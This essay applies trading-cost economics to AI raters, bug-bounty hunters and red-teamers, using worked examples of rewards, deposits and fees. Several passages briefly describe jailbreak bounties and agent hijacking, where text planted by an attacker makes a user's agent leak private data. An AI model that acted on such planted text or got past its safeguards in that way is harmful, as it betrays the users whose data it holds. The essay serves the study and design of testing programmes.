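# Who stays when participation is costly: pay, fees and skill among AI raters, bug hunters and red-teamers

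## The people who rate, probe and report on AI systems, and what taking part costs them

Companies that build AI systems rely on people outside their own staff to judge, test and attack those systems. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on their judgements. Bug-bounty hunters search a company's software for security flaws and report them in the hope of a reward. Red-teamers try to make the model give answers or take actions that its developer has tried to prevent. One person may do more than one of these jobs. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engages people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, found the same wording in the documentation of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.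 Anthropic does not publish what these workers earn.

Taking part requires time and sometimes money, and it can bring legal risk or distress. Most of these people can quit at any time, and those who find the return too small do. The people who leave may differ in skill from those who stay. If the more skilled people leave first, the developer gets worse ratings or fewer reports of real flaws, possibly without noticing. Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets, where a trading cost can change the balance between informed traders, who act on private information about an asset's value, and noise traders, who act for unrelated reasons.

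For all three groups, a *contribution* is one rating, report or attack attempt that someone submits to a programme. The *pool* is everyone who may contribute to that programme. A person's *hit rate* is the probability that a contribution from them is correct or valid, and the *skill mix* is the spread of hit rates among the people who take part.

### From a rating to a trained model

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, describes how a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, came to rate AI. She had moved into content marketing before AI automated much of that work. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV, and Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.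 On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Mercor paused the project two days after she began and later cancelled it. Her next assignment was to judge real users' conversations with a chatbot on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, and that they have no set hours. They work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

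The simplest rating task is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score predicting how much people will like it. It then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

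P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the true scores of the two answers and θ, between 0 and 1, is the rater's commitment to the task. Suppose A is better by two points. A fully committed rater (θ = 1) picks it 88% of the time, a half-committed one 73% of the time, and a rater with θ = 0 flips a coin. Nothing in a single careless choice marks it as careless. A developer that assumed full commitment would take the 73% to mean that A is better by one point, half the true gap, and the reward model would carry that mistake into training.

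### From a flaw report to a payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how bug bounties work at Google, which publishes a maximum reward for each type and severity of flaw. A hunter picks a target, searches for as long as they like with no contract for their time, and files a report. Google's security engineers then assess the quality of the report, the severity of the flaw and the damage it could do. This work of checking which contributions are valid is called *triage*. Most reports do not lead to a bug that a product team needs to handle, and some of the bugs found are duplicates. Reviewers set the final reward, with bonuses or penalties for things such as the quality of the write-up. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries across all its programmes.

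AI developers run similar schemes. Under the rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with bug hunters, a report must include steps that reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty in March for safety problems in its AI agents, such as text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data. A model may respond differently to the same input on different runs, so OpenAI set the threshold for reproducibility at half of all attempts. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

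### What a red-team attempt is for

Most of the prize money for red-teamers is for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all five questions in a biological-safety set, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. People had to apply to take part.

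A successful attack shows the developer a weakness it can try to fix. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also lists among its aims continuously checking the safeguards and testing whether the company's monitoring detects attacks in progress. Failed attacks are evidence that a safeguard holds, but the strength of that evidence depends on who made them, and even a hundred failures by novices are weak evidence.

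The large developers mostly exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. Anthropic's security programme doesn't accept them, OpenAI handles them in private campaigns, and Google has excluded them from its AI bounty, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Red-teamers therefore tend to join by application or invitation, or as hourly workers. The commercial job board AITraining.jobs lists "Red-Teaming" as a job category in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

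### What people give up and what they get back

The *participation cost* is everything a contributor gives up in order to contribute: time, money, legal risk and strain. For raters it is mostly time, much of it unpaid. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. A rater on the median figures who waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or just under $12 an hour. The paid hours can also get harder. One rater working on Google's models told the Guardian that her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about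 500 words per response (quoted in Casilli 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*).

Bug hunters may work for hours and earn nothing. They also face a legal risk that raters mostly don't, because probing a company's systems without permission can be a crime. Many programmes therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Anthropic offers one but reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits and difficulties of the work. Safe harbour ranked fourth of ten benefits. Among sixteen difficulties, slow replies and disappointing decisions from programme staff ranked highest, and fear of legal threats ranked second to last. Legal fear may rank low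 because hunters who worry about a lawsuit either choose protected programmes or never start. The survey of active hunters misses those who never start, as Akgul and colleagues acknowledge, so it probably understates how much legal risk deters people.

The main distinction in how contributors are paid is between *flat pay*, which they receive for each contribution or hour whatever its quality, and a *contingent reward*, which they receive only if someone judges the contribution valid or good. Raters usually work for flat pay, while bug hunters, and red-teamers who compete for prizes, work for contingent rewards. Piecework counts as flat pay under this definition. For example, a journalist who annotated data for Invisible Technologies told the Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, that she earned more by completing more tasks and found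 competing for them exhausting.

Flat rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour in early December 2026, and recruiters were offering lawyers $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Google's contracted raters in the United States made $16 to $21, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Part of this spread reflects expertise, and advertised rates can differ from what raters earn. But even for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. These gaps and the wider job market affect a rater's *outside option*, meaning what the rater could earn or enjoy by doing something else. The skilled raters in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include professionals facing layoffs,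 underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Some of them would presumably leave if hiring picked up, even if pay for rating stayed the same.

Bug hunters take part for more than money. Those surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked it first among the benefits, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation, which earlier researchers had treated as a strong motive, came ninth of ten. Of the 115 who reported a yearly income from bounties, 12 made $75,000 or more, but 33 made less than $1,000 and probably don't stay mainly for the money.

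### Who pays for a bad contribution

Under flat pay, careless rating mainly hurts the developer, who pays the same for a careless rating as for a careful one. The errors then pass into training because, according to Liu and colleagues, engineering teams usually treat rated data as the gold standard. Raters also face some risk, since platforms drop people whose work looks poor. Workers often don't know how platforms judge this. Longreads, introducing Dzieza's feature, quotes his description of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Under such a system, a conscientious but slow rater could lose work while a fast guesser keeps it.

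Bug bounty hunters go unpaid when their report is invalid or someone else has already reported the bug, and the developer still has to pay for triage. This arrangement works tolerably while reports take real effort to write, but it comes under pressure once AI can write plausible ones in bulk. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written false positives as "Not Applicable", though someone has to read them first.

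A red-teamer competing for a prize bears the cost of failed attempts, and the developer only has to check claimed successes. A developer that hires red-teamers by the hour pays for their failed attempts too. Under either arrangement, the developer may mistake the failures of weak attackers for evidence that its safeguards are strong.

### How many, how skilled, how hard they try

Discussions of incentives often fail to separate the number of people who take part, their skill, and the effort each one makes. A change in who takes part, as distinct from how many do, is a *composition effect*. After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, Wang and colleagues found no increase in the total number of new hunters. But a few highly productive newcomers did arrive, and veterans turned to more valuable flaws, changes that a count of new hunters would have missed.

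Skill and effort are especially hard to separate because both affect the hit rate. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when reading carefully, but guesses on half of the tasks. Their overall hit rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. A less skilled rater who reads everything carefully could have the same hit rate. A bonus for accuracy might raise the first rater's hit rate a lot but barely change the second's.

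Developers also cannot easily learn hit rates in advance. A CV or an interview shows credentials, which may not carry over to the task. Past contributions are better evidence, but most contributors have too few of them. If two of a hunter's ten reports were valid, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 3% to 56%. In the Google programme that raised its rewards, 487 people found 957 vulnerabilities over two years, about two each. Raters produce far longer records, but these show how accurate a rater is only if somebody knows the right answers.

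An engineer can usually check whether a reported security flaw exists by following the steps in the report. People still argue about how severe the flaw is, and therefore how much it is worth, but seldom for long about whether it exists. Jailbreaks are less clear-cut. It is fairly easy to check whether the model answered a forbidden question, but deciding whether the answer could do any harm takes judgement. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine would find.

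Preferences are even harder to score. Liu and colleagues point out that a photograph in an image-labelling task has a correct label, whereas most language tasks have no clearly correct answer. If 60% of careful readers prefer answer A, the other 40% have not made a mistake, and a developer that scored raters by agreement with the majority would penalise some of its most thoughtful raters. Developers have tried to get around this by spending billions of dollars on professionals who write explicit criteria for good work in their fields, like those Katya's first project produced. A rater can then be right or wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. But the quality of the criteria is still a matter of professional opinion, so a rater's hit rate always depends on whose judgement the developer has chosen as the standard.

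## How a trading cost changes the mix of informed and noise traders

It is easier to tell who was right in a financial market, because the value of a share becomes clearer with time and people who knew something about it in advance will usually have made money. Economists can therefore study which traders leave when trading becomes more expensive. Much of their work concerns *financial transaction taxes*, which are small percentage charges on each purchase or sale.

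Supporters of trading taxes hope to change the mix of traders. Keynes suggested taxing share trades to curb speculation, and in 1978 James Tobin proposed a 1% tax on currency trades (Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann, 2022, *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*). In 1989 Joseph Stiglitz argued that markets contain too much noise trading and that a tax would mainly discourage noise traders, so prices would follow real values more closely. Opponents replied that informed traders pay the tax too and may also leave, though markets need them to correct the prices that noise traders distort.

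### How the market maker sets prices

The standard model for this question comes from a 1985 paper by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In the model, a dealer called a *market maker* quotes an *ask* price, at which anyone can buy, and a *bid* price, at which anyone can sell. Traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. The market maker must quote prices before knowing who will arrive and cannot tell which traders are informed.

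Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and 20 of every 100 traders are informed. Each informed trader has a private signal, such as an early look at a company's sales figures, that is right 65% of the time. The other 80 are noise traders, who may need cash or want to hedge a risk. Half of them buy and half sell, whatever the asset is worth.

If the asset is worth 100, 13 informed traders get a good signal and buy. Together with 40 noise traders, that makes 53 buyers. If the asset is worth 0, only 7 informed traders buy, which makes 47. So when someone asks to buy, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is 53/(53 + 47), or 53%, and its expected value is 53. A market maker who charged less would lose money on average, and a rival would undercut one who charged more. The ask is therefore 53 and, by the same reasoning, the bid is 47. For any other informed share, the ask is

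ask = 50 + 15 × (informed share)

A trader with good news values the asset at 65, 15 more than a trader with no information does. The difference reflects the quality of the signal.

Each trade then changes what the market maker believes. After one purchase the expected value is 53. The next bid is 50, because a sale would bring the expected value back to 50, and the next ask is about 56. If the asset is really worth 100, purchases will outnumber sales in the long run and the price will climb towards 100, so private information enters the public price without anyone announcing it.

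### Who pays the informed traders

An informed buyer in this example pays 53 for something they value at 65, for an expected profit of 12. A noise trader who buys pays 53 for something worth 50 on average, for an expected loss of 3. Per hundred traders, the 20 informed ones gain the 240 that the 80 noise traders lose, and the market maker breaks even.

Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, adds a choice that Glosten and Milgrom's leaves out, which is how much to trade. One informed trader knows the asset's value exactly. The noise traders submit orders that add up to a random number, and the market maker sees only the combined total. If the asset's value has a standard deviation of σ_v and the noise traders' total has one of σ_u, the informed trader's expected profit is

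profit = σ_v × σ_u / 2

Doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's profit, because a large informed order is easier to hide among other large orders. The informed trader scales the order to the noise, so if σ_u halves, the order halves too and the price reveals as much as before. In Kyle's model, observing the price always halves the uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as variance.

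Both models take the number of informed people as given. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), asked why anyone would pay to become informed. If prices reflected all information, research would earn nothing and nobody would do it, so prices could not reflect all information. They concluded that a market settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong often enough to make research worth paying for. In their model, more noise draws more people into research until the extra return is gone.

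A trading tax reduces informed traders' income directly, because they pay it on their own trades, and indirectly, when it causes the noise traders they profit from to leave.

### What happens when trading costs 11

Suppose that everyone in the example must now pay 11 to trade, and that this drives out the half of the noise traders with the least pressing reasons to trade, leaving 40. If all 20 informed traders stayed, they would make up a third of the market and the ask would rise to 55. An informed buyer would then pay 66 in total for something they value at 65, and would lose 1.

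So some of the informed traders leave. As they do, the market maker has less to fear from each purchase and lowers the ask. Once the ask reaches 54, an informed buyer just breaks even and nobody else has a reason to go. Setting 50 + 15 × (informed share) equal to 54 gives an informed share of 4/15, or about 27%. With 40 noise traders, that leaves 14.5 informed traders out of the original 20, which means that about 27% of them have left. (That the two percentages are nearly the same is a coincidence.)

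| Per 100 original traders | No cost | Cost of 11, if all informed traders stayed | Cost of 11, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Informed traders | 20 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Informed share of trades | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| Ask | 53 | 55 | 54 |
| Informed trader's profit after the cost | 12 | −1 | 0 |

The tax does improve the mix, as its supporters would argue. A purchase now raises the price by 4 instead of 3 because it is more likely to come from an informed trader. But there are also fewer informed trades, and the total number of trades has fallen by almost half.

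The cost raises the informed share of traders by a third, but someone observing the trades learns no more about the asset's value. Suppose all the traders act at the opening prices and the observer counts purchases minus sales. If the asset is worth 100, purchases exceed sales by 6 on average without the cost, against random variation of about 10. With the cost, the average excess is 4.4 and the random variation about 7.4, so the ratio of the two barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.59. The distinction between the share of informed participants and their number matters for bug hunters as well as traders.

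The result depends heavily on who leaves. If instead the noise traders all have pressing reasons to trade, so that none of them leaves, and the cost is 13, an informed buyer would lose 1 at the old ask of 53. Informed traders would therefore leave until the ask fell to 52. Only 12 of the 20 would then remain, and their share would be down to 13%. At any cost above 15, no informed trader would take part, however many noise traders there were, because the signal is worth at most 15.

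### Which group reacts more

In *Trading Costs and Informational Efficiency*, Dávila and Parlatore (2017) derive a general condition under which a trading cost makes prices less informative. Investors who trade mostly on information must be more elastic than those who trade mostly to hedge, meaning that they cut their trading more sharply in response to the cost. If the hedgers are more elastic, the cost makes prices more informative.

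Davila and Parlatore also found that if all investors are alike at the outset, each trading partly on information and partly to hedge, price informativeness does not depend on the level of the trading cost. The cost reduces both kinds of trading together, much as the informed order in Kyle's model shrinks along with the noise. For investors who differ, the abstract of the version published in 2021 states only that the effect can go either way, "depending on the source of heterogeneity".

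The analysis so far holds the quality of private information fixed. Dávila and Parlatore show that when investors can choose how much information to acquire, a trading cost leads them to acquire less, which makes prices less informative. This applies Grossman and Stiglitz's point to a tax. A change in the mix of traders that looks favourable in the first month could fade as the remaining informed traders cut back on research.

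Theory therefore doesn't determine whether a trading cost raises or lowers the share of informed traders. The effect depends on which group responds more to the cost, which has to be measured. That is difficult because exchanges record trades but not why people made them.

### Italian and New York stocks

Cipriani and colleagues have tried twice to get around this problem, with opposite results. Both times, they fitted an extended version of Glosten and Milgrom's model to the record of purchases and sales from a market without a tax, then simulated the fitted market with a tax.

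In the extended model, private news arrives on some days and not on others. Informed traders know that there is news, but their signals about its direction vary in quality. The noise traders' reasons for trading also vary, from slight to pressing. Everyone compares their own valuation with the price and buys only if

own valuation > ask × (1 + tax rate)

A tax removes the traders whose valuations are closest to the market price, whether they are informed or noise traders. Most informed traders stay if their signals are precise, because their valuations then tend to be far from the price, but they leave before the noise traders do if their signals are poor.

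Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*, studied trades in 15 mid-sized companies on the Italian stock exchange from before Italy introduced its own tax in March 2013. In the median stock, an informed trader's signal was wrong 41% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Informed traders made 62% of the trades on days with news. A simulated tax of 0.05% cut that share to 45%, and a tax of 0.1% cut it to 33%. At 0.2%, informed trading in the median stock stopped.

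The precision of the signals largely explains why such small taxes had such a large effect. When good and bad news are equally likely, the model has a simple formula for the tax rate at which the last informed trader leaves:

maximum tax = signal precision × size of the news

Precision here counts as 1 once the best signals are conclusive. In the median Italian stock it was 0.37, and good news raised the share's value by about 0.5%. Multiplying the two gives a limit of a little under 0.2%. Cipriani and colleagues calculated a median limit of 0.17% across the 15 stocks.

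As a result, a 0.05% tax widened the average gap between price and true value in 14 of the 15 stocks. The exception was Landi, where informed traders had unusually precise signals. Their share of trading rose with the tax, and prices became more accurate.

Three years later Cipriani and colleagues applied the method to 2017 trades in 60 New York Stock Exchange companies, 15 drawn at random from each quarter of the market by company size. In this sample, a tax slightly raised the informed share of trades and brought prices closer to true values.

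| | Italian stocks | New York stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, all mid-sized | 60, of all sizes |
| Simulated trades a day without a tax | 34 | 3,661 |
| Chance that an informed trader's signal is wrong | 41% | 3% |
| Informed share of trades on days with news: no tax | 62% | 1.7% |
| Same, with a 0.05% tax | 45% | 1.8% |
| Same, with a 0.2% tax | 0% | 1.8% |
| Average gap between price and true value: no tax | 12 | 32 |
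| Same, with a 0.2% tax | 15 | 30 |

The Italian figures are medians across stocks, while the New York trading figures come from simulating one stock with median characteristics. The gaps are on a scale where 100 is the difference between the value after good news and the value after bad news.

The New York improvement is small, even though the informed traders' signals were much better than the Italian ones. Cipriani and colleagues explain that this advantage shrinks during the day. As the price approaches the true value, it already agrees with most informed traders' signals, and the remaining profit no longer covers the tax. Meanwhile, some noise traders want to trade against the direction of the price for reasons of their own, and their valuations are still far enough from it to make trading worthwhile. So the tax keeps removing informed traders even in a market where they are the less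 elastic group.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The private news was similar in size in both samples, at about 0.5% of the share price in Italy and 0.6% in New York, so its size does not explain the difference. The models are also similar. Both use the same rule for who trades, although the 2019 version allowed noise traders to be people who wrongly believe they know something, while the 2022 version treats them as people with a real need to hedge.

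Signal precision is the more likely reason, and the exceptions within each sample support it. Informed traders had poor signals in five of the 60 New York stocks, four of them among the smallest companies, and these five behaved like the Italian stocks. A 0.05% tax cut their informed share from 56% to 32% and raised the average gap between price and value from 10 to 13. Landi, the one Italian stock with precise signals, behaved like most of the New York stocks.

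When signals are poor, the price can also get stuck. If a run of purchases takes the price to 95 in the worked example with a cost of 5, a trader with the 65% signal would value the asset at about 97 after good news and 91 after bad news. Both valuations are within 5 of the price, so no informed trader trades. Only noise traders remain, and because their trades reveal nothing, the price stays near 95 even in the one case in twenty when the asset is worth nothing. For a stock with the median characteristics of the five in New York, a 0.05% tax left the price stuck on the wrong side on up to 2% of days with good news and 9% of days with bad news. At 0.2%, the figure for bad news was 57%.

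The Italian result calls for caution, however, because the method infers who was informed from the pattern of trading. Unusually busy days suggest that there was news, and an imbalance between purchases and sales suggests whether the news was good or bad. In one Italian stock, Ternienergia, the estimated precision was practically zero, meaning that the "informed" traders knew there was news but not which kind. A burst of trading unrelated to news might look much the same. If some of the Italian stocks' poorly informed traders were really noise traders on a busy day, their departure did less damage than the model implies.

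Stocks also traded at very different rates in the two markets. To fit the model, Cipriani and colleagues had to decide how long a gap between trades counts as a trader choosing not to trade. They used five minutes in Italy, where the median stock traded about 21 times a day, and one second in New York. They tried other intervals in both studies, and in New York these made little difference to the most important estimates. But the shares of informed traders in the two samples are hard to compare directly, because a "trader" is a five-minute slot in one and a one-second slot in the other.

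A change in the mix of traders does not reliably make prices more or less accurate. Among the smallest quarter of New York companies, a 0.05% tax reduced the informed share of trades from 8.1% to 6.0%. Cipriani and colleagues say the tax made prices in this group less accurate, but in their figures the average gap shrank slightly, from 14.4 to 14.0. One possible reason is that a decision not to trade is also informative. If informed traders would have reacted to big news, a quiet hour suggests there was none.

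Even where the tax made prices more accurate, it hurt noise traders. In the New York model, they trade to reduce a risk or because they need the money, so they lose out when a trade no longer happens. At a rate of 0.2%, they lost about 8% of the total benefit they could have had from trading. For every dollar the tax raised, they lost another 36 cents from trades that did not take place.

In both studies, people can't choose whether to become informed, so neither includes the fall in research that Grossman and Stiglitz would expect. The improvement in New York was only a few percent, so even a modest fall in research could cancel it.

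### An experiment with 96 traders

In a laboratory, experimenters know which traders are informed because they hand out the information. For *The Limits of Noise Trading* (2005, first draft), Bloomfield, O'Hara and Saar recruited 96 MBA students at Cornell University and divided them into eight cohorts of twelve. Each cohort traded 24 securities in turn, for two and a half minutes each.

Each security in the experiment paid 50 laboratory dollars plus two random numbers, each between −25 and 25. Four of the twelve students were informed: two knew the first number and two knew the second. Another four were "liquidity traders", who had to buy or sell a set number of shares or pay a penalty of $100 for each share they missed. The last four had no information and no target, so they did not have to trade. Bloomfield and colleagues call them noise traders. Trades in half of the securities cost $2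 each.

Before fees, the informed traders made an average of $142 per security at the expense of the liquidity traders, who lost $61, and the noise traders, who lost $81. The noise traders lost more than the liquidity traders, who were forced to trade, and noise traders who traded more tended to lose more.

With the fee, the average noise trader's trades per security fell by 36%, from 40 to 25, while the average informed trader's fell by 15%, from 48 to 41. The informed traders' share of all trading therefore rose from about 35% to about 38%, the composition effect that Stiglitz predicted. But prices hardly became more accurate. The average distance between a transaction price and the true value fell from 14.65 to 13.76, a difference that could easily be chance.

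One reason may be that the informed traders stayed in the market but changed how they traded. Bloomfield and colleagues scored each trader's orders from −1, if they always pushed the price away from the true value, to +1, if they always pushed it closer. For orders that informed traders executed immediately at the best available price, the average score fell from 0.21 without the fee to 0.03 with it. On securities whose value was far from 50, where private information was worth most, the informed traders' profits before subtracting the fee fell from $275 to $162.

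In the published version, *How Noise Trading Affects Markets* (Bloomfield, O'Hara and Saar, 2009), the tax instead reduces informed and uninformed trading "by approximately the same amount", so it does not change the effect of noise trading on the accuracy of prices. Noise traders in the draft chase trends and supply little liquidity, but in the published paper they trade against recent price movements, and their presence narrows the gap between bid and ask.

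The published conclusion deserves more weight, and the draft's statistics were not strong evidence against it. The fall in noise trading was statistically significant and the fall in informed trading was not, but that does not establish that the two falls differed in size, especially with only eight independent cohorts. The experiment gives at most weak evidence that a tax changes the mix of traders, and no evidence that it makes prices more accurate.

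The experiment also tested a fairly mild fee. An informed trader's number moved the security's value by $12.50 on average, so a $2 fee took only a modest part of their advantage, whereas the cost of 11 in the worked example took most of it. The students could trade less, but they could not leave. The liquidity traders had to meet their targets, and the informed traders had already received their information for free. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that in a real market a tax might drive away people who trade to manage their savings, and that prices and liquidity would then probably suffer.

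### The French tax

On 1 August 2012 France began charging 0.2% on purchases of shares in its larger companies. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, measured the effect by comparing the change in the taxed shares with the change in untaxed shares. They had data on different types of trader, which most earlier researchers lacked.

Trading in the taxed shares fell by about 10% on average. The most active shares, for which the exchange paid rebates to fast traders who supplied liquidity, were barely affected. In the rest, trading fell by 20% and market quality clearly declined. Colliard and Hoffmann found no support for the idea that the tax improved the market by changing who traded. Their results fit the opposing view that when traders leave, even uninformed ones, the rest find it harder to trade and to correct mistaken prices.

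High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade within fractions of a second, were effectively exempt from the tax but cut their activity by 35%, more than any other type of trader. They traded less because the gap between bid and ask prices had widened and there were fewer other people to trade with. A model in which each person weighs only their own tax bill would not predict this drop.

Institutions that traded frequently reduced their holdings of French shares, and institutions that held shares for longer increased theirs. Supporters of the tax had predicted this kind of shift, but it did not bring the better prices they expected. Short-term investors may not have been the noise traders. Colliard and Hoffmann's data classify traders by speed and portfolio turnover, neither of which identifies informed traders, so their evidence against a helpful composition effect comes from the market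 as a whole.

The French figures are also a check on the simulations. The New York model predicts that a 0.2% tax will cut trading by 42%, about four times the average fall in France. The French tax covered only large companies in a different market, so the two numbers need not match, but the model's estimates are probably more reliable for the direction of an effect than its size.

Sweden had a worse experience in the 1980s, when its tax was 1%. According to Cipriani and colleagues, 60% of the trading in the eleven most traded Swedish shares moved from Stockholm to London, where investors could trade them without paying the tax.

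## The decision to contribute, and what the resulting pool can find

Before filing a report, a bug hunter weighs the expected gain against the cost, much as a trader who faces a tax does before a trade. A red-teamer does the same before entering a contest. The expected gain depends on the hit rate and the reward. These decisions determine who joins the pool, and therefore what the pool can find.

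### When a report is worth filing

Suppose a programme pays a reward R for a valid report. It may also charge an *entry fee* F, which contributors do not get back, or require a *deposit* D, which they lose if the report is invalid. For someone with a hit rate of p, filing a report is worthwhile if

p × R − (1 − p) × D − F − cost of effort > outside option

The rest of the participation cost is the cost of effort. If each hour of effort is already valued at what the person could earn elsewhere, as in the example below, the right-hand side is zero, because otherwise the same hour would count twice.

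Economic models of bug bounties use versions of this condition. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, define a hunter's payoff as the bounty times the number of valid finds, minus the value of the hunter's time, which differs between types of hunter. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), the cost includes the time it takes to understand the software and set up an attack, and the other programmes the hunter passes up. The cost can be negative, because some people enjoy the search enough to do it for nothing.

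Three people might send reports to a hypothetical programme that pays $1,000 for each valid one. An expert puts $300 of effort into a report and has a 60% chance of being right. An honest beginner puts in $50 and has a 10% chance. A mass submitter generates reports with AI for $1 each, and 1% of them are valid. These numbers are illustrative.

| Expected gain per report | Expert | Honest beginner | Mass submitter |
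|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 reward | $300 | $50 | $9 |
| Reward cut to $250 | −$150 | −$25 | $1.50 |
| $1,000 reward, $100 deposit | $260 | −$40 | −$90 |
| $1,000 reward, $20 fee | $280 | $30 | −$11 |

With a $1,000 reward and no charges, all three take part. Cutting the reward to $250 drives out the expert and the beginner but not the mass submitter. The lowest reward someone will accept is their cost of effort divided by their hit rate, which is $500 for both the expert and the beginner but only $100 for the mass submitter. A programme that responds to a flood of bad reports by paying less may therefore lose its best contributors long before the bad reports stop. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that in 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, accepted that lower rewards make the work less attractive to some professional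 and highly skilled researchers.

Charges have the opposite effect. The expert loses a $100 deposit four times in ten, at an average cost of $40, and can easily afford it. The beginner loses it nine times in ten, at an average cost of $90, which is more than the $50 they expected to gain, so they leave. A $20 fee removes only the mass submitter, but this is because the charge is smaller, not because it is a fee. Any deposit between about $10 and $55 would have done the same.

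In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100. He says reports with a 1% chance of success used to be rare, because thinking up a possible attack took far more work than checking it. Now they take little work to produce, and the company offering the reward does all the work of checking them. Cohen would ideally refund the deposits of people who make earnest mistakes. In the example, the beginner would stay if the programme refunded the deposits on at least 45% of their invalid reports.

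The condition assumes that people know their own hit rates. A beginner who wrongly believes that 40% of their reports are valid would expect to gain $290 even with the $100 deposit, and so would pay it. Losing a few deposits might correct the mistake, but until then the deposit selects for confidence as well as skill. People also differ in how much risk they can bear. The beginner has a 35% chance of earning nothing from ten reports that take $500 of effort.

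Contributors can also raise their hit rate by checking their findings before filing them. Laszka and colleagues show that hunters have no reason to do so if invalid reports cost them nothing, since checking takes time and discarding a bad report saves no money. A deposit gives them a reason to check. If the beginner can find out for $20 whether a finding is real, and files only the real ones, they gain $30 on average for each finding, even with a $100 deposit, because they never lose it. The deposit would then keep the beginner in the programme and remove the nine in ten of their reports that are invalid. A mass submitter whose software could check a finding for less than $9 would also stay and send only valid reports.

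### Why paperwork costs skilled people more

Many of the costs of participating come from the time it takes. Two hours of paperwork costs $30 to someone who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere and $300 to someone who could earn $150.

If these two people are the beginner and the expert, and the programme requires the paperwork for every report, the expert's expected gain falls from $300 to zero, while the beginner still gains $20. With a $30 fee instead, the beginner would still gain $20, but the expert would gain $270. So a rule that takes time can drive out skilled people whom a fee would keep, even if the two are equally burdensome to a beginner. The paperwork would also deter a mass submitter who had to do it by hand. But if AI can produce acceptable paperwork, the burden falls mainly on people who insist on doing it properly.

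Experts do some required tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of a flaw, faster than beginners. But in this example the expert would have to be ten times as fast for the requirement to cost them both the same.

The hourly earnings also explain why the expert and the beginner had the same minimum reward. The expert's $300 of effort is two hours' work, at 0.3 valid reports an hour. The beginner's $50 is three hours and 20 minutes, at 0.03 an hour. The expert is ten times as productive but could also earn ten times as much elsewhere, so both need the same reward per report. If the expert could earn only $75 an hour elsewhere, they would accept as little as $250 and stay longer than the beginner as rewards fell. If they could earn $300 an hour, they would need $1,000 and would leave at the first cut.

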